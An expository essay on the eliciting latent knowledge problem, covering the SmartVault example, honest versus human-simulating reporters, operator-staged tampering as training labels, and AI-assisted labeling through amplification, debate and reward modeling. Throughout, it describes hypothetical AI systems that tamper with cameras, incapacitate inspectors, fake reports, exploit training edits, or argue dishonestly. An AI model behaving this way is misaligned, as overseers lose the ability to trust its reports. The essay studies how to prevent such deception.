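# Using AI Assistance to Build and Label Training Scenarios for Honest AI Reporting

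## The problem: an AI that knows more than the people training it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem. "Latent" means that the knowledge shapes the system's predictions without appearing in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning machine learning systems with human interests, published the work in December 2021. Developers usually teach a system to answer questions by showing it many questions with the right answers, but here they don't have the right answers to the questions that matter most. One group of proposals tries to get around this through the training data. People stage situations whose true outcome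 they know, and use AI assistants to stage and label situations too sophisticated for them to manage alone. Whether this could work depends on what goes wrong without it, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* explains with a story about a diamond.

### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, the moving parts that can stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators together, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose footage that model scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has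 to understand the actions, so a strong search may find defenses that no person would have thought of.

The search is flawed because it scores footage, and some action sequences lose the diamond but keep the footage perfect, by leaving a fake on the pedestal or by tampering with the camera. A faked picture of a safe diamond scores as well as a real one and may even score better. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano described a precursor of the SmartVault and pointed out that an invented scene can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about.

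More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. A human inspector who visits the vault is just another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Owners could refuse to use AI that picks plans they can't understand, but if such AI turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build it anyway.

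Their preferred solution relies on the fact that a model must take camera tampering into account to forecast the resulting footage correctly. Suppose a robber hangs a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip must have represented the screen somewhere in its computation. People also understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room. If the owner could ask whether the footage shows what is really happening, and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked.

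The reporter is an added component that would answer questions in ordinary language. One can picture the predictor as working in two stages. It first works out what is going on, then turns the result into video. The reporter branches off after the first stage and shares all of that stage's computation. Training it requires labels, which are the answers that the training process treats as correct. In hard cases people would often supply wrong labels, because the footage would fool them too. The baseline method therefore uses only cases that people can label with confidence. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its actions are simple enough to follow, and anyone watching would notice if it tampered with a sensor. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly here will keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI takes over.

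This hope is reasonable because the predictor already contains an account of the situation, and translating that account into human language may be the most natural way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, but they worry that a quite different reporter would do just as well in training.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

When Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* announced the work, it located the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. To make that tractable, Christiano and colleagues assume that both models are Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and multiplying these together gives the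 probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Running such a model forwards is easy, because it involves starting at the top and drawing a value for each variable in turn. But working backwards from an observation to its causes can be very hard, because it requires finding the explanations that fit the observation.

Let $v_1$ be the footage before the vault acts, $a$ the actions, $v_2$ the footage afterwards, and $z$ everything else in the predictor's net, which might include the voltage on a wire or the position of a robber. Given $v_1$ and $a$, the predictor computes $P_{AI}(z, v_2 \mid v_1, a)$. The person who labels the case has a net with different variables, $h$. This person sees $v_1$, $a$, and $v_2$, infers $P_H(h \mid v_1, a, v_2)$, and reads the answer off the variables the question concerns.

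The desired reporter is the direct translator, which applies a function $f$ to the predictor's variables to get values for the person's variables, $h = f(z)$, and answers from those. Suppose the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for each point in space recording what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and checks which of the person's values covers that spot, without using what the camera shows.

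The human simulator instead extracts only $v_1$, $a$ and the forecast $v_2$ from the predictor, discards $z$, and runs the human's own inference, $P_H(h \mid v_1, a, v_2)$. Its answer is what a person would believe after seeing that footage and those actions.

An example from the appendices of the ELK report puts numbers on the difference. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Over the general run of plans, the vault succeeds 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that the diamond merely looks safe. Now take the plans that share some innocuous-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory, which can corrupt neighboring locations and in the end the camera. The predictor has picked this up and puts the chance of tampering, given the feature, at 49%. A person notices the feature, makes nothing of it, and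 stays at 1%. Suppose the forecast footage shows a safe diamond. The person started out thinking tampering and a real rescue equally likely, and so ends up at

$$P_H(\text{tampering} \mid \text{looks safe}) \approx \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.01} = 0.5$$

whereas the predictor's own figures give roughly $0.49/(0.49+0.01) = 0.98$. The human simulator reports even odds that the diamond is there. The direct translator, attached to the same predictor and looking at the same forecast, reports that it is almost certainly gone. With a plan that arouses no suspicion at all, the human simulator just answers that the diamond is safe.

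Christiano and colleagues also write out both reporters as code for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, so the problem does not depend on the vagueness of words like "diamond". The predictor tracks possible histories of every cell. The people in this world see only counts of living cells in large blocks, from which they infer objects such as gliders. To answer whether an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of all cell histories that contain the matching pattern there. The human simulator reduces each history to block counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

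The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers throughout the baseline's training set, because it contains only cases where a person can work out the truth from the footage and actions. Both reporters therefore get the same loss, the score for error that training tries to minimize. Nothing in the data leads gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce the loss, to favor honesty, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Mistaken labels make things worse, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and assume flawless labels. They argue that there are several promising ways to reduce the error rate, and that the two reporters would still tie if it were zero.

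The reporters start to give different answers once a strong AI finds plans whose effects a person could not work out from the footage and the actions. If training has produced a human simulator, the owner still has the original problem that the search favors plans that would fool a person.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses this pair of terms to frame its problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes telling "make the world good" apart from "make the user think the world is good" as a real technical problem.

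Christiano and colleagues accept that no neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but they think real predictors will probably do something similar at least part of the time. They argue that it would be odd for a sound method to fail just because a predictor reasoned in this simple way, and they see no reason why a messier model should be easier to make honest. The Bayes net is therefore a test that a method has to pass, but passing it would not be enough. This seems right, though it leaves open how often real training would end in a human simulator.

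### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if three conditions hold. First, the model must understand the question, and it is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete that a person can easily grasp. Third, the model must know better, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

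The last condition depends heavily on the word "know", for which the paper offers informal signs but no formal definition. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this improves the model's predictions. People make the final judgment. That would be a serious weakness if the cases were close, but they are clear when, for example, a vault AI forecasts a perfect picture because it is about to install a convincing fake.

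A method isn't judged on borderline questions. Swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the original is clearly robbery, but people could disagree about replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, so a method can give either answer without failing. The reporter also doesn't have to explain ideas that people lack. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. A reporter that attributes this to chance has not failed, because people had no better explanation in mind. But if the machines make him say that the capital of France is Paris, a reporter that says he learned it at school has failed, because people do have a definite idea of how he comes to know that. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that this narrow kind of honesty may be enough for safety, because people who can reliably find out whether they are safe can leave the harder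 questions to their wiser future selves.

### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues tested the baseline with one round of a game that they use as their research method. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker replies with a test case, which is a possible world that specifies how the predictor and the humans think. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method. The game ends when nobody can break the method on paper, or when a test case defeats every method anyone can think of.

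The breaker can win with a single world, however unlikely, as long as it is possible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, then rejects the story because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He keeps a weaker version, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level than ours or alien to us.

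Christiano and colleagues hold methods to this standard because they fear that a method which works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. Thinking of one way a method could fail is also much quicker than building it and measuring how it behaves. Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. In 2021 he gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that the approach's main drawback is that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

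So a counterexample of this kind shows that a method could fail but provides very little evidence about how likely that is. Christiano's more recent estimate, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), covers alignment and control methods in general. He sees a 20–30% chance that the existing ones break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He writes that even optimists expect methods that rely on catching bad behavior to run into trouble once people with advice they can't trust fail to recognize such behavior when someone points it out.

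The builder's method must also be competitive with an unaligned benchmark, meaning the same AI trained with no attempt to make it honest. Training the honest version may use only slightly more computation than training the benchmark, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's own. The finished system also has to run about as fast and do its original job about as well. Otherwise, as with the SmartVault, somebody will deploy the unaligned system instead. The requirement rules out some otherwise attractive answers, such as having people study each plan for as long as it takes to understand it.

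The baseline failed because people labeled every case by judging the footage and actions, and a human simulator computes exactly those judgments. If the labels came from someone who knew what had really happened in cases where the footage would mislead anyone else, they would favor the direct translator over the human simulator. A person who stages the tampering has that knowledge, and AI assistants might help people get it for tampering that no person could devise alone. Can training cases built this way separate the two reporters at a competitive cost, or will some dishonest reporter always fit the better labels too?

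## Scenarios whose outcome the human operator knows

The simplest way to get labels that don't depend on the footage is to put a trusted person in charge of the vault. In the first strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, this operator runs the actuators by hand and tries to fool human observers. The observers still see the actions and the camera record, but the operator supplies the answers that the reporter has to match in training. The operator has to protect the diamond in some cases and steal it in others, because otherwise a reporter could fit the labels by always answering "stolen".

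Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the strategy with an operator who takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, so skillfully that no observer could tell. A reporter that copied the observers would answer that the diamond is safe. The operator knows that it is gone, so training penalizes that answer. A direct translator would find the theft in the predictor's computation and report it, and training would reinforce that answer.

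Different people understand different things, so several operators could each label the cases they understand best. Christiano and colleagues treat the group as sharing one Bayes net that combines its members' knowledge, and don't think the details of the combination affect the argument.

### Why choosing an action reveals more than watching it

The operator doesn't have to be cleverer than the observers. An operator starts with an effect they want, such as a camera that shows an old picture, looks for one idea that would produce it, and builds the plan around that idea. They therefore have unusually accurate and confident beliefs about the few variables involved. Observers see the finished actions and have to guess which of many possible ideas led to them.

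Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer of equal ability happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

Some illustrative numbers show what this costs a reporter that copies observers. Suppose the operator picks one of the 100 vulnerabilities at random, the observer checks three, and a check always reveals an exploit if there is one. The observer then misses the tampering with probability

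$$P(\text{miss}) = 1-\frac{3}{100} = 0.97$$

In 1,000 cases of staged tampering, the observer would wrongly judge the camera untampered about 970 times. The operator labels all 1,000 cases as tampering, so a reporter that reproduces the observer's verdicts gets about 970 wrong.

A more careful observer wouldn't clear the camera after only three checks. If the operator tampers in half of all cases, the probability of tampering after three clean checks is

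$$\frac{0.5\times 0.97}{0.5\times 0.97+0.5}\approx 0.49$$

This observer gives sensible probabilities, but they are close to 50%, while the labels are either yes or no. Under the logarithmic loss that developers commonly use, a reporter that copied these probabilities would have an average loss of about 0.98 bits per case, compared with 1 bit for always answering 50% and zero for a reporter that is always certain and right.

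An observer who made fifty checks would still miss half of the tampering, and the search can be much larger than a list of a hundred. If an exploit left signs only as a particular combination of three of the hundred vulnerabilities, the observer would have 161,700 combinations to check. Christiano and colleagues note that the space of possible ideas is generally exponentially large, and their extreme case is encryption. An operator who writes a text and encrypts it knows what it says, but an equally able observer would take exponentially long to work it out. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and an observer with no better method than trying a trillion of them every second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

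*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) described the same asymmetry as a problem for overseers five years before the ELK report. A weak agent produces something, and a stronger agent has to judge it. The weak agent might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hand over only part of its answer. The stronger agent can find solutions, but most of them don't match that part, so it can't tell whether the part belongs to a valid solution. When an AI runs the vault, people are the judge, and they may not even be the stronger party. The operator strategy puts them on the easier side of the asymmetry, at least while they are making training data.

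An operator who chooses an action knows what it was meant to do, but an exploit can fail without any visible sign. The operator would then report tampering when the camera was working normally. Operators can catch many such failures by walking into the vault afterwards, but some wrong labels will probably get through, and training on them favors a reporter that copies the labeler. The error rate a developer can tolerate depends on the amount of data. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any rate significantly below 1 in 10,000 would do, whereas getting a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of about one in a billion. They suggest finding the few examples that most influence the trained reporter, then relabeling them more carefully or discarding them.

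Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random slips. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI will end up reproducing its evaluator's judgments, mistakes included, if it earns as much reward as possible under every change in conditions and can learn to predict the mistakes the evaluator makes in training. An operator who always overlooks the same kind of failed exploit would be making predictable mistakes of this sort.

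### A reporter that checks everything a person could check

Even flawless labels from operators would rule out only a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. The operator found vulnerability 9 using concepts that the observer also has, and the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. The observer lacked only the time or luck to consider the right idea.

Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a new dishonest reporter, which keeps the human model of the world but searches it far more thoroughly. In the illustrative numbers, it checks all 100 vulnerabilities where the observer checked three, identifies number 9 as the one the actions exploit, and outputs the answer that the camera can't be trusted. That is about 33 times the work, which is unlikely to be difficult for a machine. In the notation introduced earlier, the observer only roughly approximates $P_H(h\mid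 v_1,a,v_2)$, while this reporter computes it exactly. It is still a human simulator, but it matches every label the operator can supply.

Exact inference is generally infeasible, as the encryption example shows. The counterexample works without it, because the thorough simulator can make the best inferences it can from the forecast footage within human concepts. It will sometimes get a label wrong, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this happens only when the predictor has also failed to detect the tampering. The direct translator then gets the label wrong too, because it can only report what the predictor has inferred.

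Suppose the operator hacks the camera through a software vulnerability, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look fine. The predictor must have identified the vulnerability. A person could have thought of it too, so a reporter that searches human concepts as hard as it can will also find it. This reporter and the direct translator both answer correctly and get the same loss. No example in the training set favors the direct translator.

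However, a predictor could forecast normal footage without noticing the exploit, because footage of a vault usually shows a safe diamond. The direct translator would then report that the diamond is safe, and the operator's label would mark that answer wrong. A thorough simulator that checked the whole list might even do better. Operators could avoid many such cases by staging thefts in which the footage would look alarming if the tampering failed, for example with a robber already in view. To forecast a quiet room, the predictor would then have to account for the robber's disappearance. But this would only let the direct translator do as well as the simulator.

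Christiano and colleagues themselves raise a more promising objection. The direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, while the thorough simulator has to redo that inference within human concepts. If operators could stage cases in which the predictor succeeds but the simulator runs out of computation, their labels would favor the direct translator.

Operators would need problems that are hard to solve using human concepts but easy for the predictor, and whose answers they already know. Encrypted text may not qualify, because a predictor that sees only the encrypted text can't recover the original, so both reporters could fail. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset that would work when combined with a penalty on the reporter's computation. They leave the idea for further research and describe it as much more hopeful than the alternatives they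 had examined until then.

### Attacks that no operator can plan

The thorough simulator becomes dangerous when a strong AI finds attacks that human concepts don't cover. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting physical principles of transistors that people don't understand, under conditions that look innocuous. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the thorough simulator doesn't.

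More checking wouldn't help, as the earlier example of repeated memory access shows. The person's even odds followed exactly from their model, and the model was wrong. A reporter with unlimited time and the same model would give the same answer. Operators wouldn't build training cases around this attack, because nobody could think of it.

An operator might still hit on the attack by accident. They would be as surprised as the observers if they noticed, but more likely they would see normal footage and label the diamond safe, which would penalize the direct translator for answering correctly.

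The same thing can go wrong after training. Suppose the reporter has learned to predict how the operator of a plan would answer, and the vault AI proposes the transistor attack. A human operator could have chosen those actions only by chance and would not know what they did, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

This way of reasoning requires an enormous coincidence. If the attack depended on, say, 40 yes-or-no choices, a person choosing at random would produce it about once in a trillion attempts. A sensible reporter should look for a better explanation of where the plan came from. Christiano and colleagues concede this, but they find it plausible that a reporter would still generalize this way, because it would never have seen anything so improbable in training. They also point out that a more likely explanation could create a worse problem. For instance, the reporter might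 infer that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions. What "the operator" would say in that situation is no guide to the truth.

An operator can sometimes label an attack correctly without understanding it, though. For example, the operator might go into the vault after a lucky accident and find the pedestal empty. A later post from the Alignment Research Center examines a more systematic version of this idea. Anyone who takes over a camera has to specify what it will show, and a slightly different plan might make it show something physically impossible. People would then see that something was wrong, and they could flag the original plan because it resembles the one they caught, even if they had no idea how either worked.

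In the post's counterexample, changing any action makes the AI's plan fail. The AI first computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. Changing any one action then prevents the tampering, so people have no visibly bad plan to compare with the hidden one. Less contrived cases could arise in a chaotic environment, where a change at step 17 might affect which actions are feasible at step 140. The post describes these as possible failures and doesn't estimate how likely they are. For attacks that would still work after small changes, comparing plans could still give operators some labels that they couldn't get by thinking up the attacks themselves.

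Friedl and colleagues prove a more general version of the counterexample. Suppose an evaluator judges every training situation correctly but would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set. If the training method does not distinguish between AIs that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. In the vault example, the operator is the evaluator and the transistor attack is the situation outside the training set.

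The proof assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables and that the evaluator has a correct model of how these variables affect one another, so it doesn't depend on undiscovered physics. It shows that training may go wrong if the evaluator can't observe the fact in question and sometimes guesses wrong, but it doesn't show how often. It also covers only methods that reward behavior, so methods that look at how the AI arrives at its answers might still work.

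### Staging an event and editing a model

Researchers use the word "intervention" both for staging an event and for changing what the predictor represents, but the two provide very different evidence. The second is tempting when nobody can stage the event, as with an attack that relies on unknown physics.

Friedl and colleagues describe interventions that change the environment. One of their examples is a wind gauge that jams and always shows calm weather. Someone who jams the gauge on purpose knows that its readings are now worthless, while the AI encounters the consequences through its ordinary inputs. In the operator strategy, the operator likewise changes something in the vault and lets the consequences follow without intervening further, and the label records what happened.

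Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a method that edits the predictor's internal state. A person asks the reporter a question and then picks a different answer from the one it gave, such as that the diamond is gone. The training procedure looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer. It then reruns the parts of the predictor's computation that depend on the change and asks the reporter more questions. The person judges whether the new answers are plausible. For instance, if the diamond is gone, a scale under the pedestal should show less weight.

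This method won a prize, but it doesn't produce labels based on an outcome the operator knows. Nobody has taken the diamond, so there is no outcome to know, and the person can judge only whether the answers are consistent with each other. The edit also depends on the reporter the method is supposed to test, because an edit counts as removing the diamond when that reporter outputs that the diamond is gone.

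The Alignment Research Center describes a dishonest reporter that exploits this. It monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If the signal has an unusual value, the reporter treats it as a coded description of the imagined change and gives the answers a person would give after imagining it. Altering the signal can be a much smaller edit than changing everything the predictor has computed about the diamond, so the search for the smallest edit selects that edit, and the answers pass every plausibility test.

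An honest reporter might also be hard to edit correctly. A predictor could store its beliefs as a list of claims in some internal language, with the position of each claim depending on what the predictor detected first. There would then be no fixed place to edit the diamond's location. A staged theft avoids both difficulties, because the diamond is gone regardless of how the predictor stores that fact or what the reporter outputs about it.

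Simulated vaults are a possible compromise. Their designers know every true outcome and can stage thefts cheaply, including some that would be too dangerous or expensive to try in a real building. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could make the simulations realistic and varied enough. A predictor trained only on simulations would probably be less competitive than one trained on the real world. If developers train on both, the reporter may translate directly in simulation and do something else outside it. Better AI could provide learned simulators, but people would then need an honest account of what was happening inside them, which brings back the original problem.

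## What AI assistance adds to the operator

No operator can plan the transistor attack with the ideas people already have, so the next strategy is to give operators new ideas. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean changing one's picture of the world by reading, studying, weighing arguments and running experiments. They doubt that ordinary science could keep up with AI systems that learn extremely quickly, so they propose having AI assistants do much of the work. An operator who learns what the assistants found could then stage attacks that nobody could stage before.

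### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues leave most of the details open, because they expect their eventual counterexample to apply to every version. In outline, the procedure would go like this:

1. AI assistants study the vault's equipment, suggest hypotheses about how it can fail, and propose experiments to test them.
2. People run the experiments with the assistants' help. They keep the hypotheses that survive and that they can follow, so their model of the world gains new variables and new dependencies.
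3. An operator uses this larger model to design a sequence of actions that an unassisted operator could not have found.
4. The operator carries out the plan, finds out whether it worked, and records the true answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there.
5. Developers train the reporter to give these answers, and the cycle starts again.

The earlier example of repeated memory access, where the human simulator stayed at even odds and the direct translator reached 98%, shows why this helps. Suppose that assistants measure how often such access corrupts the camera, and people correct their estimate. An operator can then corrupt the camera this way on purpose and take the diamond. When the label is "tampering", the two reporters' losses are

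$$-\log_2 0.5 = 1 \text{ bit} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

for the unassisted human simulator and the direct translator respectively. Training now favors the direct translator over a simulator that knows only what unassisted people know.

The operator should also use the same kind of memory access in plans that do not tamper with the camera. Otherwise a reporter could fit the labels by treating the access pattern as a sign of theft, without using any of the predictor's information about the camera.

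### Understanding, designing and judging

The assistants help people understand a mechanism, design an intervention that uses it, and judge what happened afterwards. A correct label needs only the judgment. For example, an operator who finds the pedestal empty after an attack can label the result correctly without understanding how the attack worked.

Understanding and design matter because they determine which cases there are to label, but they are different skills. Someone could know that a memory cell can disturb its neighbor and still not know which locations to read, and how often, to make a camera show yesterday's picture. An operator could also run a finished plan from an assistant without understanding it. This is fine if people can inspect the outcome. Otherwise, the operator has to take the assistant's word for what the plan did, and is no better off than the owner was without a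 reporter.

Some outcomes leave nothing obvious to inspect. If a plan replaced the camera feed for ten seconds last night, the pedestal looks the same as before. But an operator who understands the exploit can work out what traces it should have left, such as changed values in the computer's memory, and look for them. So to make the judgment, people need either an outcome they can check directly or a mechanism they understand well enough to know what to check.

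All of this assumes that the assistants don't mislead the people they help. Christiano and colleagues call misleading assistance the obvious concern and point to debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as possible answers. Loosely, all three train AI only on tasks that people can break down, level by level, until a person can evaluate each piece directly, or on tasks whose evaluation can be broken down this way. Christiano and colleagues assume that the methods work, because they think a gap would remain even then. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

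### Splitting a question until a person can answer the parts

Amplification suits the job of understanding a mechanism. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have a person $H$ answer a hard question with several copies of the current assistant $X$. The person picks a subquestion, $X$ answers it, the person picks another, and eventually the person combines the answers. They write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this team and train $X$ to predict what the team would answer. In simplified form, with $X_t$ for the assistant after $t$ rounds,

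$$X_{t+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_t)$$

At first $X$ answers at random, so the person works alone and can only answer easy questions. Once $X$ has learned to copy those answers, the person can handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ learns these in turn. The team only has to do a little better than $X$ alone for $X$ to have something to learn. Even so, if every question splits into ten and the splitting goes six levels deep, the final assistant does the work of a team that answers a million simple questions.

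A person might, for example, use the assistant to work out whether a plan would leave the camera showing the real room. The plan opens some doors, adjusts the lights and reads one location in the vault computer's memory 200,000 times. The person could first ask which equipment each step affects, and learn that only the memory reads involve the computer that handles the camera feed. They could then ask which memory locations are physically next to the one being read and what they store. The assistant might answer that one neighbor holds the setting that determines whether the camera software sends live or recorded pictures.

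That leaves the question of whether repeated reading can change a neighboring value. Nobody in this example has heard of such an effect, so the person splits the question again and asks how to test for it. The assistant suggests writing a known pattern into a spare chip of the same type, reading one location 200,000 times, and comparing its neighbors with the original pattern. Anyone can make that comparison, since it involves only two short lists of numbers. If some of the values have changed, the person can combine the answers and conclude that the plan may switch the camera to a recording. They have also learned a general fact about memory chips that an operator can use in new plans.

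Splitting a question into narrower ones can be inefficient, as long as the subanswers help at all. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, for example, break a comparison of two public transit designs into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into dozens of narrower questions. But the trained assistant generally won't reproduce these steps when it answers later. It might just reply that the plan switches the camera to a recording. That could help an operator judge a case, but people who want to learn the mechanism would need to keep the intermediate questions and answers, or ask for an explanation separately.

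The method takes a lot of people's time, so a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, then produces most of the training data. In experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, which is encouraging for a method that has to be competitive. However, a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, so the experiments provide no evidence that people could do the same for questions about transistors.

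*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines amplification with a safeguard against misaligned assistants. The person and the assistant together inspect the model being trained, and do so again whenever its training target changes.

### Arguing down to a fact that a person can check

Debate gives the person less to do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

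In a debate about the same vault plan, debater A says that the camera will show the real room, and debater B says that it won't. B points to the 200,000 reads and claims that they will change the neighboring value that controls the camera. A replies that reading a memory location never changes its neighbors. B describes the test on the spare chip, which the judge can have someone repeat. A can no longer dispute the effect, so A claims that the vault uses a newer chip that is immune to it. Now the judge only has to read the part number on the vault's chip. If it matches the chip in the test, B wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute about a large piece of software, which comes down to which version of a library is installed.

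The judge hears only one line of argument. If each statement allowed ten replies and the debate lasted six statements, there would be a million possible lines. The line the judge hears can be good evidence about all the others if both debaters are strong, because each would have used a better reply if there had been one. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches two professionals play a game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

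Debate seems to have an advantage over basic amplification because nobody has to think of the right subquestion. An exploit might leave signs in only one of the 161,700 possible combinations of three vulnerabilities. A person splitting up the question wouldn't know which combination to ask about, but a debater who had found it could name it. Irving and colleagues add that amplification can match this advantage if developers train an AI questioner to look for inconsistencies in the assistant's answers.

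Debate can also handle computations that are too long for anyone to follow. Suppose the debaters disagree about what a program in the vault does over a million steps. A states what the computer's memory will contain at the halfway point and at the end, B says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds a single step is left, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, and the judge can check that step. But Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the process contains no randomness. Otherwise a dishonest debater can choose a random outcome at each step that is plausible by itself, even though the combination is extremely improbable. Memory errors may be partly random, so a debate about the transistor attack could have this problem.

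A debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, if an attack might have compromised every sensor, arguments alone won't establish whether the diamond is still there. Debate can help people understand the attack and decide what to inspect, but someone still has to carry out the inspection.

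Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with another weakness. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that are so hard that the opponent can't find the faulty one, even if both know that there is a fault somewhere. In their version, one AI splits a claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability. The first AI can then dispute a probability, but it has to say in which direction it is wrong. Imagine an argument that a plan is safe because fifty subsystems will all behave normally. The second AI might give each of these a probability of 98%. If they are independent, the chance that all fifty hold is

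$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

The argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw in it. But a correct argument that depends on fifty such delicate steps would also fail, unless it could be made in a less delicate way. The operator might therefore never hear some true explanations of attacks on the vault.

These methods needn't slow down the finished assistant much. Irving and colleagues note that it can answer without holding a debate after training. During training, an AI that takes a series of actions needs a separate debate for each one, but a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts could judge most of these debates.

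### Using one assistant to evaluate the next

Recursive reward modeling may be the most natural choice for designing an intervention. In reward modeling, people give feedback on what an agent achieves, a reward model learns to predict their feedback, and the agent trains to score well with it. People don't have to know how to do the task, as long as they can recognize a good result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) extends this to results that people can't evaluate alone. People train a first agent, $A_1$, with ordinary feedback, and then agent $A_{k-1}$ helps them evaluate the work of agent $A_k$.

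At the vault, $A_1$ might learn to summarize equipment logs and to compare the computer's memory before and after a plan. People can rate this work themselves. With help from $A_1$, they can then rate a second agent, $A_2$, that designs thefts meant to leave the footage unchanged. They only need to establish whether the diamond is gone, whether the footage failed to show this, and which step was responsible, so they don't need to know how to find an exploit. $A_2$ could then help them evaluate a third agent that finds subtler exploits.

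All of this relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. If an assistant only answers that the diamond is safe, checking the answer may be as hard as working it out from scratch. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again once the assistant also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. Many of the labels for the reporter are yes-or-no answers, so assistants that help with the judging should have to give reasons.

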